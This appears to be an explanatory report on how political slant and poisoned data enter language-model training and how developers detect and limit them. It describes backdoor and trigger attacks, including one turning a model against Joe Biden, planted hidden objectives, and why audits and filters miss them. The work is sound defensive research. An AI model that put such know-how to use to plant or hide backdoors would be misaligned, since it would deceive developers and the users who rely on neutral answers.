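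Part of the problem comes from the training loss, which multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the multiplier is 0.01, and the token that states the fact contributes very little to the calculation. The team removed this multiplier and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. This worked because a few tokens carried each fact. The correction might help less with slant, which can run through a whole answer.

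A high influence score doesn't guarantee that an example contains what the investigator is looking for. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a certain fact or grammatical pattern, to check that the models had learned it from those sentences. The examples with the highest scores were relevant on average but didn't always contain the fact or pattern. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026) attribute behaviour to a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a concept, instead of to a single test answer. That seems better suited to a political lean, which no single answer captures. Their simplest version performed about as well as standard influence functions and was more than ten times faster.

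*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports the most encouraging result on real training data. It traced a harmful behaviour in Olmo 2 to contaminated preference data that nobody had planted deliberately. Filtering out the identified examples reduced the behaviour by 63%, switching which answer counted as preferred reduced it by 78%, and removing the contributions of problematic source models reduced it by 85%. The last method requires a record of which model wrote each answer.

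Scoring examples individually can still mislead, because the effect may come from a combination of them. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, showed that poisoned examples that have little effect alone can plant a backdoor when combined with certain clean ones. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting the examples. Different methods can also give different results for the same data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever method supports their claim. This is a clear risk in disputes over whose data slanted a model. The best check is to retrain the model without the suspect examples.

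OLMoTrace, a tool described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), searches the training data for passages that match an answer word for word, which requires no estimation. The matches show which documents the model could have seen, but not whether they caused the answer. The search can also miss slant, because a model can select facts one-sidedly without copying anyone's wording.

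### Listing what preference data rewards

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start instead from the data and predict what a model will learn from it. They analysed Dolci, Olmo 3's preference data, with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool OpenAI's researchers used to find the "toxic persona". They grouped features that tend to occur together into concepts, and grouped pairs of answers with similar content.

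For each pair i and concept m, they calculated a score u that is positive if the concept is more common in the chosen answer and negative if it is more common in the rejected one. They then compared the average score inside a group k with the average outside it:

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \bar{u}_m(\text{inside } k) - \bar{u}_m(\text{outside } k)$$

Suppose the concept of border security averages 0.3 in pairs about immigration and 0.1 in all other pairs. The difference of 0.2 suggests that the data rewards mentions of border security specifically in answers about immigration. The subtraction is necessary because chosen answers may be longer and so contain more of many concepts.

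The team trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data with DPO and compared the predicted changes with the actual ones. The predictions explained 90% of the variation between concepts (R² = 0.9). A second version, which looks for concepts that the data rewards only in response to particular kinds of request, explained 58%. The team measured the changes on requests from Dolci itself, so the predictions may be less accurate for other requests.

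The analysis also found pairs in which the chosen answer complied with an unsafe request. After DPO, the model did worse on standard tests of resistance to such requests. Few-shot prompting can show in advance which way a dataset will move a model, but this analysis also identifies the examples responsible.

The method could suit political slant because, unlike the counts by Ceron and colleagues, it compares the two answers in each pair. But the team reports no test of political lean. Many of the groups in the second version contained only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model noticeably. A person would still have to decide whether rewarding mentions of border security amounts to a slant.

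### Comparing internal activity

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tried to work out what a model had learned without seeing its training data. They gave the original and tuned versions the same 10,000 passages of unrelated web text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's average internal activity h from the tuned model's:

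$$\bar{\delta}_j = \bar{h}_j^{\,\text{tuned}} - \bar{h}_j^{\,\text{original}}$$

The researchers identified the words most closely associated with this difference. They also added the difference to the tuned model's activity while it answered ordinary requests. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments", and with the difference added, the model responded to a request for a joke by pitching high-growth shares.

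An agent based on GPT-5 used these results to try to identify the purpose of the training for 33 models. With the results and five questions to each pair of models, it identified the general purpose for 91% of them, compared with 39% when it had 50 questions but no information about internal activity. It also got much of the detail right for 30% of the models when it had the results, compared with 1% from questions alone.

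These models were trained on data about a single theme, which left an unusually strong trace. When the team mixed the data with an equal amount of ordinary web text, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, roughly the grade for naming the topic. Broad chat training left little or no trace, so the method would probably miss a slant as diluted as the one-in-50 mixture that Chen and colleagues tested.

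### Finding a poisoned task from outputs

An auditor who can't see a model's internal activity can compare its outputs with those of the original model. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) presents a way to do this for the attack in PoisonForge, where the task itself is the trigger. It assumes that the attacker can add examples to the dataset but can't change the original model or the training method. The auditor can query both models and see the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens, but has no access to the training data, the parameters or a clean tuned model for comparison. The auditor also has a list of 141 tasks, which must include the poisoned one.

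The first stage looks for the tasks on which tuning changed the model most. The original model continues each of 4,229 prompts by up to 64 tokens. Both models then read the same text, and the auditor compares the probabilities that the tuned model (p) and the original model (b) give to each possible next token w:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w p_w \ln\frac{p_w}{m_w} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w b_w \ln\frac{b_w}{m_w}, \qquad m_w = \frac{p_w + b_w}{2}$$

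D ranges from zero, when the models agree exactly, to about 0.69. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other reverses them, D is 0.37. The auditor averages D over each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

In the second stage, the auditor collects 90 answers from each model on each of those tasks and searches for words or short phrases that recur in the tuned model's answers but never appear in the original's. If one appears in at least 60% of the tuned model's answers, the auditor classifies the model as poisoned. Comparing the answers with the original model's reduced false alarms at this stage from 96 to none in 430 tests on clean models.

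| Model | Poisoned models | Poisoned task correctly identified | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 108 | 56 | 0 of 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 108 | 61 | 1 of 9 |

Many of the missed attacks were weak. In 53 of the Llama models, the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers on the target task, and the method identified the task for 45 of them. But an attack that works half the time could still do harm. With only ten poisoned examples, the second stage detected 15 of 36 models even when the team specified the task to check.

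In a larger set of 30 clean models, the method flagged one, because that model often wrote "make sure" when summarising dialogues. As with filters for training data, false alarms would outnumber correct detections if poisoning were rare. If 1% of models carried a successful attack, about one flagged model in five would be poisoned.

The method's main weakness is that it depends on a list of tasks. When the team removed the poisoned task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. Checking every task with the second stage doesn't solve this, because it wrongly flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. Access to the models' internal activity didn't improve the ranking of tasks. The first stage put the poisoned task in the top three for 73 models, while two comparisons of internal activity did so for only 25 and 29.

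The first stage could help detect political poison. It also worked on the attack that Yan and colleagues had used against Joe Biden. In one test, it ranked the targeted kind of request first among 47 for all four pairs of models. But the second stage searches for repeated wording, and hostile answers about Biden may not share a phrase, so a person or a judge model would have to read them. The method is even less suited to annotator bias, which is usually spread thinly across many subjects.

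This kind of audit is practical for a company that buys a tuned version of an open model, because the original is public. Customers of a closed chatbot usually can't query the untuned version.

### Questioning the model

An auditor testing a model's politics needs a set of questions, a judge and a scale. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) gives a judge model two reference texts, one left-wing and one right-wing. The judge identifies how each text creates its slant, then rates the answer from 1 (as left-wing as the first text) to 5 (as right-wing as the second), with 3 for a balanced answer. The reference texts make the scale concrete, but they also determine its midpoint. If the left-wing text is mild and the right-wing text is extreme, an answer halfway between them leans right.

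A developer that tests its own model chooses the questions, reference texts and judge. The result is more credible if the developer publishes all three and outsiders can repeat the test with their own questions. Asking people from both political sides whether they approve of the answers is a stronger check than adding more judge models, because the models may share the same political slant.

A general lean is fairly easy to detect this way because it affects answers to many political questions, and a hundred partisan answers are enough to reveal a split of 70 to 30. Behaviour with a trigger appears only if a question contains the trigger. Let t be the share of the auditor's questions that contain it and a the attack success rate on those questions. The probability of seeing the behaviour at least once in N questions is

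$$P = 1 - (1 - ta)^N$$

In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, 26 poisoned examples made 26% of answers about Biden negative. If one in 1,000 of an auditor's questions concerns Biden, the auditor has a 2.6% chance of seeing a planted negative answer in 100 questions and needs about 11,500 questions for a 95% chance. An auditor who already suspects that Biden is the target has a 99.8% chance of seeing one with 20 questions about him.

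Researchers also test auditors by planting a hidden objective in a model and checking whether the auditors can find it. Minder and colleagues describe work by Bricken and colleagues (2025), whose AI agents uncovered a planted goal and built their own tests of the model's behaviour. This shows that an audit can succeed even when the auditor doesn't know the goal beforehand, but a goal that affects many answers is easier to find than a slant on one subject.

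Some triggers are broader than the attacker intended, which makes them easier to find. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that a backdoor attached to a set of related phrases was also triggered by prominent US political figures in general. An auditor could therefore discover it by asking about a politician the attacker had not targeted.

Other tools search for the trigger directly. Sun and colleagues tried a scanner that prompts a model to reproduce memorised training text, then checks that text for possible triggers. It flagged two of the four models that had a trigger phrase, but none of the 18 whose trigger was a task. A trigger that is a political subject would probably be hard to find for the same reason, because users can raise the subject without using any particular phrase.

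## How can annotator bias be reduced?

Developers can do most about annotator bias before they collect data, when they choose the annotators and write the instructions for them. Later corrections work only on biases that someone has already identified, and developers can't tell from the ratings alone which answers a neutral group would have preferred.

### Before collection

A developer who wants a balanced group of annotators has to decide which characteristics to balance. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, an open preference dataset from Meta with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In each country the team formed a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by politics.

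Their own survey of 15,000 people in the same countries suggests that this may not be enough. For everyday requests, participants chose between answers that expressed different values, such as religious or secular ones. Opinions varied widely within every country, so a group with the right mix of ages and nationalities can still lean one way. It is safer to ask potential annotators for their views, state the intended mix and publish the actual one. The intended mix could be equal numbers from left and right, or the proportions in the population.

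The developer should also test whether the examples in the guidelines steer annotators' answers. In 2022, Parmar and colleagues recommended building a pool of varied examples and showing each annotator a different random selection. Adding more examples may not help, since the benchmarks whose annotators exaggerated a pattern in the examples had fairly long lists of them. For political subjects, a developer could have two small groups write answers, one with the sample answers and one without, and compare which facts each group selects.

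A limit on how much one person writes matters too. According to figures that Geva and colleagues published in 2019, the five most prolific of CommonsenseQA's 132 annotators wrote about 70% of it. If s_j is the share written by annotator j, the average lean of the dataset varies by chance as much as if N people had contributed equally:

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

For CommonsenseQA, N is only about 10. If no annotator may write more than 2% of a dataset, N is at least 50. The limit should apply to each political subject separately, because someone who writes 2% of the dataset could still write half of its answers on abortion.

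### During collection

Every answer and rating should carry a code for the person who supplied it, and annotators' assignments should overlap. If two groups never rate the same pairs of answers, a developer can't tell whether the groups lean differently or saw different answers. In Community Alignment, at least ten people rated each of 2,582 requests, whereas in PRISM, an earlier dataset with 1,500 annotators, only one person rated each request.

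The developer should then keep all the ratings and not just the majority's choice, because voting hides disagreement and makes the lean look stronger. In the earlier example, annotators with a lean of 0.5 chose one of two equally good answers 62% of the time. If nine such annotators rate each pair independently and the developer records only the winner, the favoured side wins 77% of the pairs.

### Testing on new annotators

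Geva and colleagues also advised developers to have different people write the training and test data. Otherwise, a model can score well by learning the habits of the people who wrote both.

Preference data may be less vulnerable to this problem. For *One Adapts to Any* (2026), Cai, Li and colleagues trained reward models on data from half of the 1,287 PRISM participants and tested them on everyone. A single shared model predicted the choices of participants in the training data 64.3% of the time and the other participants' choices 64.2%.

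This result doesn't rule out a lean that all the participants share. To check for one, a developer would need test annotators from a different supplier, or from groups missing the first time, and should report results for each political group.

### Giving some ratings more weight

If one group turns out to be too small, the developer can count its ratings more heavily. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, adapted this method from opinion polling. The weight of group g is

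$$w_g = \frac{P_g}{S_g}$$

where P_g is the group's share of the target population and S_g is its share of the annotators. Suppose two thirds of the annotators are liberal and one third conservative, and the developer wants equal influence for each side. The weights are 0.75 and 1.5, so a conservative's rating counts twice as much as a liberal's. PAIR does this by duplicating the ratings of the smaller group.

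The team tested PAIR on 3,000 tweets with simulated annotators, half of whom were more likely to find a tweet offensive. When this half was under-represented, the model's estimates of how many people would find a tweet offensive became less accurate. Duplicating their labels largely fixed this, although the model's yes-or-no judgements hardly changed. For hate speech, which was rarer, PAIR helped only on tweets the annotators disagreed about.

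Reweighting can't supply opinions that nobody in the group holds. If a dataset has three conservative annotators, doubling their weight also doubles the effect of their personal quirks.

### Correcting for a declared bias

BA-DPO, which Ferrara and colleagues presented in September 2026, doesn't require the developer to know which group an annotator belongs to. The developer declares an attribute that should not count as quality, such as an answer's length. Training then estimates the annotators' lean towards that attribute while it adjusts the language model. The loss for one rating is

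$$L = -\log \sigma(u + \beta_j d)$$

Here u measures how far training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The lean β_j and the marker d are the same as in the earlier formula, so d is 1 when only the preferred answer has the attribute. If every β_j is zero, this is ordinary DPO.

A rating changes the model in proportion to σ(−u − β_j d). At the start of training u is zero, so ordinary DPO gives every rating a strength of 0.5. Suppose an annotator has an estimated lean of 1 towards long answers. BA-DPO then gives a strength of 0.27 to a vote for the longer answer and 0.73 to a vote for the shorter one. The vote for the longer answer is weaker evidence of quality because it is expected from the annotator's lean.

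The team tested the method on two datasets. Signed-UltraFeedback, which contains the signed answers described earlier, has 7,177 pairs, with votes from 60 simulated annotators with known leans. MultiPref has 30,847 ratings from 227 real people. The main models were Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives results for the simplest version, which estimates one average lean for all annotators.

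| Declared attribute | Model | Before preference training | After DPO | After BA-DPO | Share of DPO's shift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's name | Qwen | 50% | 96% | 55% | 89% |
| Woman's name | Llama | 47% | 97% | 49% | 95% |
| Black-coded name | Qwen | 52% | 99% | 61% | 81% |
| Black-coded name | Llama | 52% | 99% | 56% | 93% |
| Length | Qwen | 289 tokens | 385 tokens | 341 tokens | 45% |
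| Length | Llama | 310 tokens | 378 tokens | 344 tokens | 50% |

The judge model's quality scores for the signed answers, with the signatures removed, were about the same after BA-DPO as after DPO.

Longer answers are sometimes better, so removing all the extra length would be the wrong goal. The team therefore checked how well the trained models predicted annotators' choices. After DPO, Qwen's predictions were 13 percentage points more accurate when the two answers differed clearly in length than when they didn't, a sign that it had learned the bias. After BA-DPO, the difference was 2 points. The team also declared Markdown formatting as a bias, but ordinary DPO had hardly changed how often the models used it, so that test is less informative.

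A second version estimated each annotator's lean. The estimates had correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with the planted leans, but the resulting language model was almost identical to the first version's. The model is trained without information about who cast each vote, so only the average lean can affect it. Developers therefore need identifiers to examine individual annotators, but not to remove an average bias.

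The method treats anything the developer doesn't declare as part of quality. When the team declared only the gender of the names, the method removed just 28% of the gender bias and none of the ethnic bias.

The team did not test this on politics, so it is uncertain how well it would work there. Their simulated annotators voted according to the same formula that BA-DPO uses, which favours the method. A simple program can count words or read a first name, but deciding whether an answer favours stricter gun laws requires a classifier. The classifiers that Ceron and colleagues used missed 41% of left-leaning news articles, and answers that a classifier missed would not be corrected.

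### What the votes can't settle

The developer has to declare what counts as bias because, as noted earlier, the votes show only how annotators' leans differ from one another. Let Δr be the difference in reward between two answers, of which only the first favours a position. Moving any amount c from the annotators' leans into the reward leaves every prediction unchanged:

$$\sigma\big((\Delta r + c) + (\beta_j - c)\big) = \sigma(\Delta r + \beta_j)$$

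In the 62% example, the votes would be the same whether the answers differed in reward by 0.5 and the annotator had no lean, or the answers were equally good and the annotator had a lean of 0.5. If a second annotator chose each answer half the time, a correction could recover the difference of 0.5 between their leans, but not whether the first leans towards the position or the second leans against it.

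The zero point has to come from somewhere else, and by default BA-DPO uses the tendency the model had before preference training. It counts the annotators' whole average preference for the attribute as bias and aims to leave the model's earlier tendency unchanged. A model that already favoured one of two answers by 70 to 30 would keep that lean. Correcting the preference data this way would therefore not remove a slant the model acquired during instruction tuning.

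The developer can also train the model towards a set target. Ferrara and colleagues took the Qwen model that chose women's names 96% of the time and Black-coded names 99% of the time, and trained it towards 50% for both without using annotators. It reached 50% and 47%. Equal rates make sense for names, but the team says that length has no comparable fair value. For gun laws, a 50% target would be a political choice, because the model would argue for each side equally often.

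The team also suggests fixing the zero point with a few ratings from annotators known to be unbiased. On political questions, people would first have to agree who those annotators are.

### Keeping several viewpoints

Some researchers model each annotator separately instead of looking for one correct average. Their main problem is a lack of data. *PerSPL* (2026) points out that a personal model has to learn from one person's ratings, without the pool of everyone's ratings that a shared model can use.

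Cai and colleagues reduce the amount each personal model has to learn. They describe annotator j's reward as a mix of K shared reward functions φ_k:

$$r_j(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{j,k}\,\phi_k(x, y)$$

They used two functions, so a new person adds only two weights, which start from values that suited earlier annotators. On PRISM, the method predicted people's choices 65.3% of the time, compared with 64.4% for one shared model. On a set of rated summaries, with up to 150 training ratings per person, it reached 69.7%, compared with 68.1% for the shared model. None of the earlier personalised methods they tested beat the shared model on PRISM.

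A related version of the method was only 38% accurate for the tenth of people whose choices it predicted worst. Luck could explain this result, so it doesn't establish that the model does worse for people with unusual preferences. If the model were 65% accurate for each person and everyone had ten test ratings, roughly what PRISM allows, the worst tenth would still average about 37%.

Ready-made reward models also have difficulty with individual tastes. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), even the best model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76% accuracy in every domain. On political questions, an accurate personal model could create another problem by rewarding answers that tell people what they already believe.

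Developers can deliberately build datasets that include several viewpoints. This requires diverse answers as well as diverse annotators, since annotators can only choose from the answers they see. Zhang and colleagues at Meta had 21 language models each write sets of four answers, generating each answer independently. On average, only 15% of the sets included an answer that expressed traditional values. When the team asked a model to write four answers together that represented diverse values, the share rose to 60%.

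They then tested whether models could learn to prefer particular values from each kind of answer set. Training on independently written answers barely changed the models. After training on deliberately varied answers, models expressed the chosen value more strongly than the original models did in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show what models would learn from real annotators.

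A developer can also ask the public which principles annotators and models should follow. In February 2025, OpenAI described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI reports that respondents largely agreed with the document and that the company made some changes where they didn't.

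This is closer to public consultation than to public drafting, because OpenAI wrote the document and decided which objections to accept. A survey can show that many people find a rule one-sided, but not whether annotators apply it evenly. OpenAI's summary also includes no measurement of the effect on its models' political answers.

### Privacy, price and accuracy

Records of who rated what can reveal annotators' politics even if nobody asked about their views. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating both annotators' identifiers and their estimated leans as personal data. They also suggest that developers could use the estimates to flag biased annotators during collection. Contractors could then lose work because of their presumed politics. A recruitment agency could reduce this risk by keeping the political information and giving the developer only codes and group totals.

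Careful collection is also expensive. Community Alignment's annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. If each comparison took three minutes, pay for the whole dataset would have been between about $330,000 and $1 million. Lambert's example of a small data contract was worth about $500,000, so a large company can afford this, but many academic groups can't.

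Balancing opinions could also make a model less accurate. Suppose annotators prefer an answer that correctly says vaccines don't cause autism, and the developer has labeled support for vaccines a bias. BA-DPO would then give less weight to votes for the correct answer, because votes based on a shared respect for evidence look the same as votes based on a shared lean. Giving two groups equal weight has a similar effect if one is wrong more often. Developers can reduce the risk by having specialists check the facts first, then asking a politically mixed group to rate only the answers that pass. Neither the BA-DPO nor the PAIR experiments measured whether political answers stayed accurate.

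### Would model annotators be less biased?

Replacing people with a single model, as with Qwen's scores for Olmo 3, makes bias uniform instead of removing it, because the model applies the same slant to every rating. Using several models may not help much. In the Meta study, the English answers of all 21 models favoured secular values and personal autonomy over tradition and security, and this range of answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. The pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved towards traditional values in Hindi. The study examined what models write, and their ratings might vary more.

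Models are also weak judges of what individuals want. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that small reward models trained on human ratings of personalised answers reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings. Stronger model judges such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well.

A statistical test may not expose a slant that most annotators share. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a procedure for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators. Its version for datasets dominated by one label compares the model with a human annotator and treats the majority vote of the remaining annotators as the correct label. A model that shares the majority's politics would do well, and a person who disagreed with the majority would look like a poor annotator.

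Models can still help by writing the answers that people choose between. In Meta's experiments, prompting one model for varied answers produced better training material than having 21 models answer independently.

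## What limits the effect of slanted or poisoned data that gets through?

Several safeguards can limit the effect of slanted or poisoned examples that developers' filters miss. Researchers have tested most of these safeguards on planted triggers or generally harmful behaviour, and few on political slant. In experiments for their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues found that a defence designed for one stage of training rarely stopped attacks aimed at another, so there is good reason to combine safeguards.

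| Safeguard | Stage | What the developer has to know | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source records, signed versions, contributor limits, quarantine | Before training | Which suppliers to trust | Mostly reasoning about how attackers get access |
| Mixing in other data | During | Nothing for generic data, the unwanted trait for selected data | Political slant (partial effect), harmful behaviour |
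| Penalty for moving away from the original model | During | That the original model is sound | Harmful behaviour |
| Steering with a persona vector | During | The unwanted trait | Harmful behaviour and other non-political traits |
| Inoculation prompting | During | The unwanted trait, and whether it has a trigger | Harmful behaviour, including one triggered attack |
| Defensive poisoning | During and just after | Neither the trigger nor the behaviour | Triggered insults and refusals |
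| Further training on good answers | After | Often the behaviour to be removed | Triggered attacks (mixed results), an existing political lean |
| Version comparison, monitoring, rollback | After | Which questions to ask or which answers to watch | Political lean, for version comparison only |

### Controls before training

If a developer records who or what wrote each example, it can later remove everything from a source that proves unreliable, as in the Olmo 2 case described earlier.

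Signed dataset versions protect against later tampering. The publisher runs the file through a hash function, which produces a short code that changes if even one character changes, and signs the code with a private key. Anyone who downloads the file can recalculate the code and check the signature. This reveals changes to a copy on a download site, but not examples that were poisoned before the publisher signed the file. Li and colleagues describe an attack in which Boisvert and colleagues poisoned records of AI agents' work during collection. Safety tools classified all the poisoned records as benign, so a signature added afterwards would have certified the poisoned versions.

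Limits on contributors work best when set as a number of examples rather than a share of the dataset. A cap of 2% per person reduces the influence of a biased annotator, but in a dataset of 52,000 examples it still allows each person 1,040. Souly and colleagues needed no more than 90 to plant a behaviour in GPT-3.5. With a cap of ten examples, an attacker would need nine accounts to supply 90, so the developer would also have to check contributors' identities.

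A developer can quarantine a new source by training a test model on it before adding it to the main dataset. The test should use only the new data, because mixing in other data can hide its effect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed ordinary helpful answers with insecure code that makes GPT-4o broadly harmful when the model is trained on it. Even when the code made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were harmful. Testing the new data alone can still miss harmful behaviour that appears only with a trigger.

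These controls protect against outsiders and later tampering, but they do little about slant from a trusted supplier. A contractor can pass every identity check and sign every file, and still deliver a set of answers about gun laws in which nearly every answer uses the same selection of facts.

### Changing how the model trains

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared safeguards that a company could apply while training a model on data it doesn't fully trust (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025). In each run, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful answers in one field (code, law, medicine or security), then checked whether the model also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions.

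The simplest safeguard was to mix in ordinary requests and answers, equal to 5% of the training set. The team also tried selecting these examples by comparing each candidate's loss under a well-behaved model with its loss under models already trained to misbehave. They chose candidates whose loss was much higher under the misbehaving models. They left out refusals, which had made the trained model's answers less coherent.

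Another safeguard is to add a penalty to the loss for moving away from the original model:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L(x, y) + \lambda D_{\text{KL}}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_w p_w \ln\frac{p_w}{b_w}$$

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities p for the next token w have moved from the original model's probabilities b. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are equal. If the original model gave two tokens 0.5 each and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.37. The divergence is multiplied by λ and added to the loss, so with the team's value of 0.1, this example adds 0.037. The penalty applies to useful changes as well as harmful ones.

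Persona-vector steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025), targets a particular trait. The developer has the model answer the same questions with and without the trait, for instance as an evil assistant and as a helpful one. Subtracting the average internal activity h in the second case from that in the first gives a vector v, which the developer adds during training with a strength α:

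$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{evil}} - \bar{h}_{\text{helpful}}, \qquad \tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

Because the vector already supplies the unwanted trait during training, the training examples put less pressure on the model to learn it. If the vector is strong enough, the examples can even push the model away from the trait. The developer removes the vector after training.

Inoculation prompting does something similar with a written instruction. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put an instruction asking for the unwanted trait before the training examples, then removed it for testing. For example, they trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction to always speak Spanish. Without the instruction, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

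They suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so the tokens that express it add less to the loss and the model learns less from them.

### What these methods prevent and what they cost

The table averages Kaczér and colleagues' results over the four harmful datasets. The last column comes from a separate, harmless task in which the model had to learn new meanings for arithmetic signs.

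| Method | Harmful answers to unrelated questions | Harmful answers in the trained field | Correct answers with new arithmetic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 18.8% | 35.7% | 37.7% |
| Random ordinary examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 38.2% |
| Selected ordinary examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 38.5% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 39.2% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 38.4% |

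Mixing in ordinary examples largely prevented the harmful behaviour from spreading to other fields, but the model still learned it in the field it was trained on. If political slant behaves the same way, mixing could keep one-sided economics answers from changing what a model says about crime, but its economics answers would stay one-sided. It is uncertain whether mixing would prevent political slant from spreading, because an equal amount of generic data only partly prevented the spread in the test by Graham and colleagues.

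The KL penalty stopped the model from learning the new arithmetic at all. It didn't lower the score on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, where the model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. The scores in the table and for Faroese come from single training runs, so small differences mean little. Kaczér and colleagues also cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that the harmful behaviour returned after a little training without the penalty.

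A developer can use the penalty without knowing what is wrong with the data, but has to accept the original model as the standard. If that model already leans left, the penalty helps preserve the lean and weakens the effect of balanced examples meant to correct it.

Steering worked well against harmful examples but badly with reinforcement learning. In a test on school mathematics with a smaller model, ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. Adding the evil vector at the strength used in the other tests made accuracy fall to 38.3%. Mixing and inoculation did not interfere with learning in this test.

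Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, measured another drawback of safeguards used during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on strongly "evil" answers, and a judge model scored how evil the trained model's answers were, from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 without a safeguard, 33.3 with steering and 31.6 with inoculation. To test whether the safeguards also blocked harmless habits, they used a version of the data written entirely in capitals. The share of capitals in the model's answers fell from 99% without a safeguard to 51% with steering and 55% with inoculation. Stronger settings nearly eliminated the evil trait but also kept the model from learning to write in capitals.

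Steering can also reduce a trait that the model already has. When the team continued training a model that was already evil, steering lowered its evil score by 61 points compared with training without a safeguard, while inoculation with a set of three prompts lowered it by 0.7 points. A single fixed prompt worked somewhat better than the set but much worse than steering. This matters for political slant because some of a model's lean may come from pretraining.

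Neither team tested a political vector. A developer could probably build one, since *The Neutral Mask* found internal directions linked to political content, but would have to know which way the data leans. Adding a right-leaning vector while training on left-leaning answers might make the model compensate by moving further left.

### Can inoculation work against a political slant?

Inoculation works only if the instruction can bring out the trait. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), prompts asking for harmful behaviour often failed to produce it, possibly because the model refused. Political slant may be easier to bring out, since commercial models readily adopted political personas in tests by Bućan and colleagues. A developer could precede suspect answers with an instruction to favour one party's positions, but would again have to know the direction of the slant. Naming the wrong side would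 make the slanted answers more surprising to the model.

To counter a triggered attack, the developer also has to suspect that there is a trigger. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code whose requests contained a trigger and 6,000 examples of secure code whose requests did not. An instruction describing the model as evil only when a request contained an unusual token greatly reduced the attack's effect, even though it didn't name the token. Instructions that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective. The effective instruction would not describe an attack triggered by ordinary questions about Joe Biden, which contain nothing unusual.

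Inoculation can also create new triggers. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models passed standard tests but became harmful when given an instruction resembling the one used in training, even one with the opposite meaning. The effect was smaller but still present when the training answers came from the model itself or included written reasoning. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to make these triggers narrower by adding the inoculation prompt only to examples with the unwanted trait and giving clean examples neutral, unrelated or negated instructions.

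### Defensive poisoning

A developer can also plant its own triggers and then train the model to ignore them, a defence Kim and Lee presented in January 2026. They poisoned 20% of Alpaca to make models insult users or refuse requests, using triggers that ranged from a rare token to a style of writing. Acting as the defender, they then added four harmless triggers, each paired with a string of random words, to 4% of the data. After training, the attacker's and defender's triggers had partly merged inside the model, so one sometimes set off the behaviour planted for the other.

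In the second stage, they trained the model further on 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand. They added each defensive trigger to each example and used the loss

$$L = L(x, y) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\frac{p(y \mid x_d)}{p(y_d \mid x_d)}\right)$$

Here x_d is the request with a defensive trigger, y is the normal answer and y_d is the string of random words. The second term lowers the loss when the model gives the normal answer a higher probability than the random words despite the trigger. Because the defensive trigger and the attacker's trigger had partly merged, training with this loss also weakened the attacker's trigger.

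The defence cut the attack success rate from between 36% and 96% to at most 3.7% across the 16 combinations of attack and model in the paper's main results. It requires no knowledge of the attacker's trigger or aim, but it makes the model worse at following instructions. Qwen3-8B followed 90.4% of test instructions correctly when trained on clean data, and between 76.6% and 88.9% after an attack and the defence. The paper reports a loss of under 7% because it compares the defended model with the poisoned one, but a developer who doesn't know whether the data is poisoned also has to consider how much ability the model might lose for no benefit.

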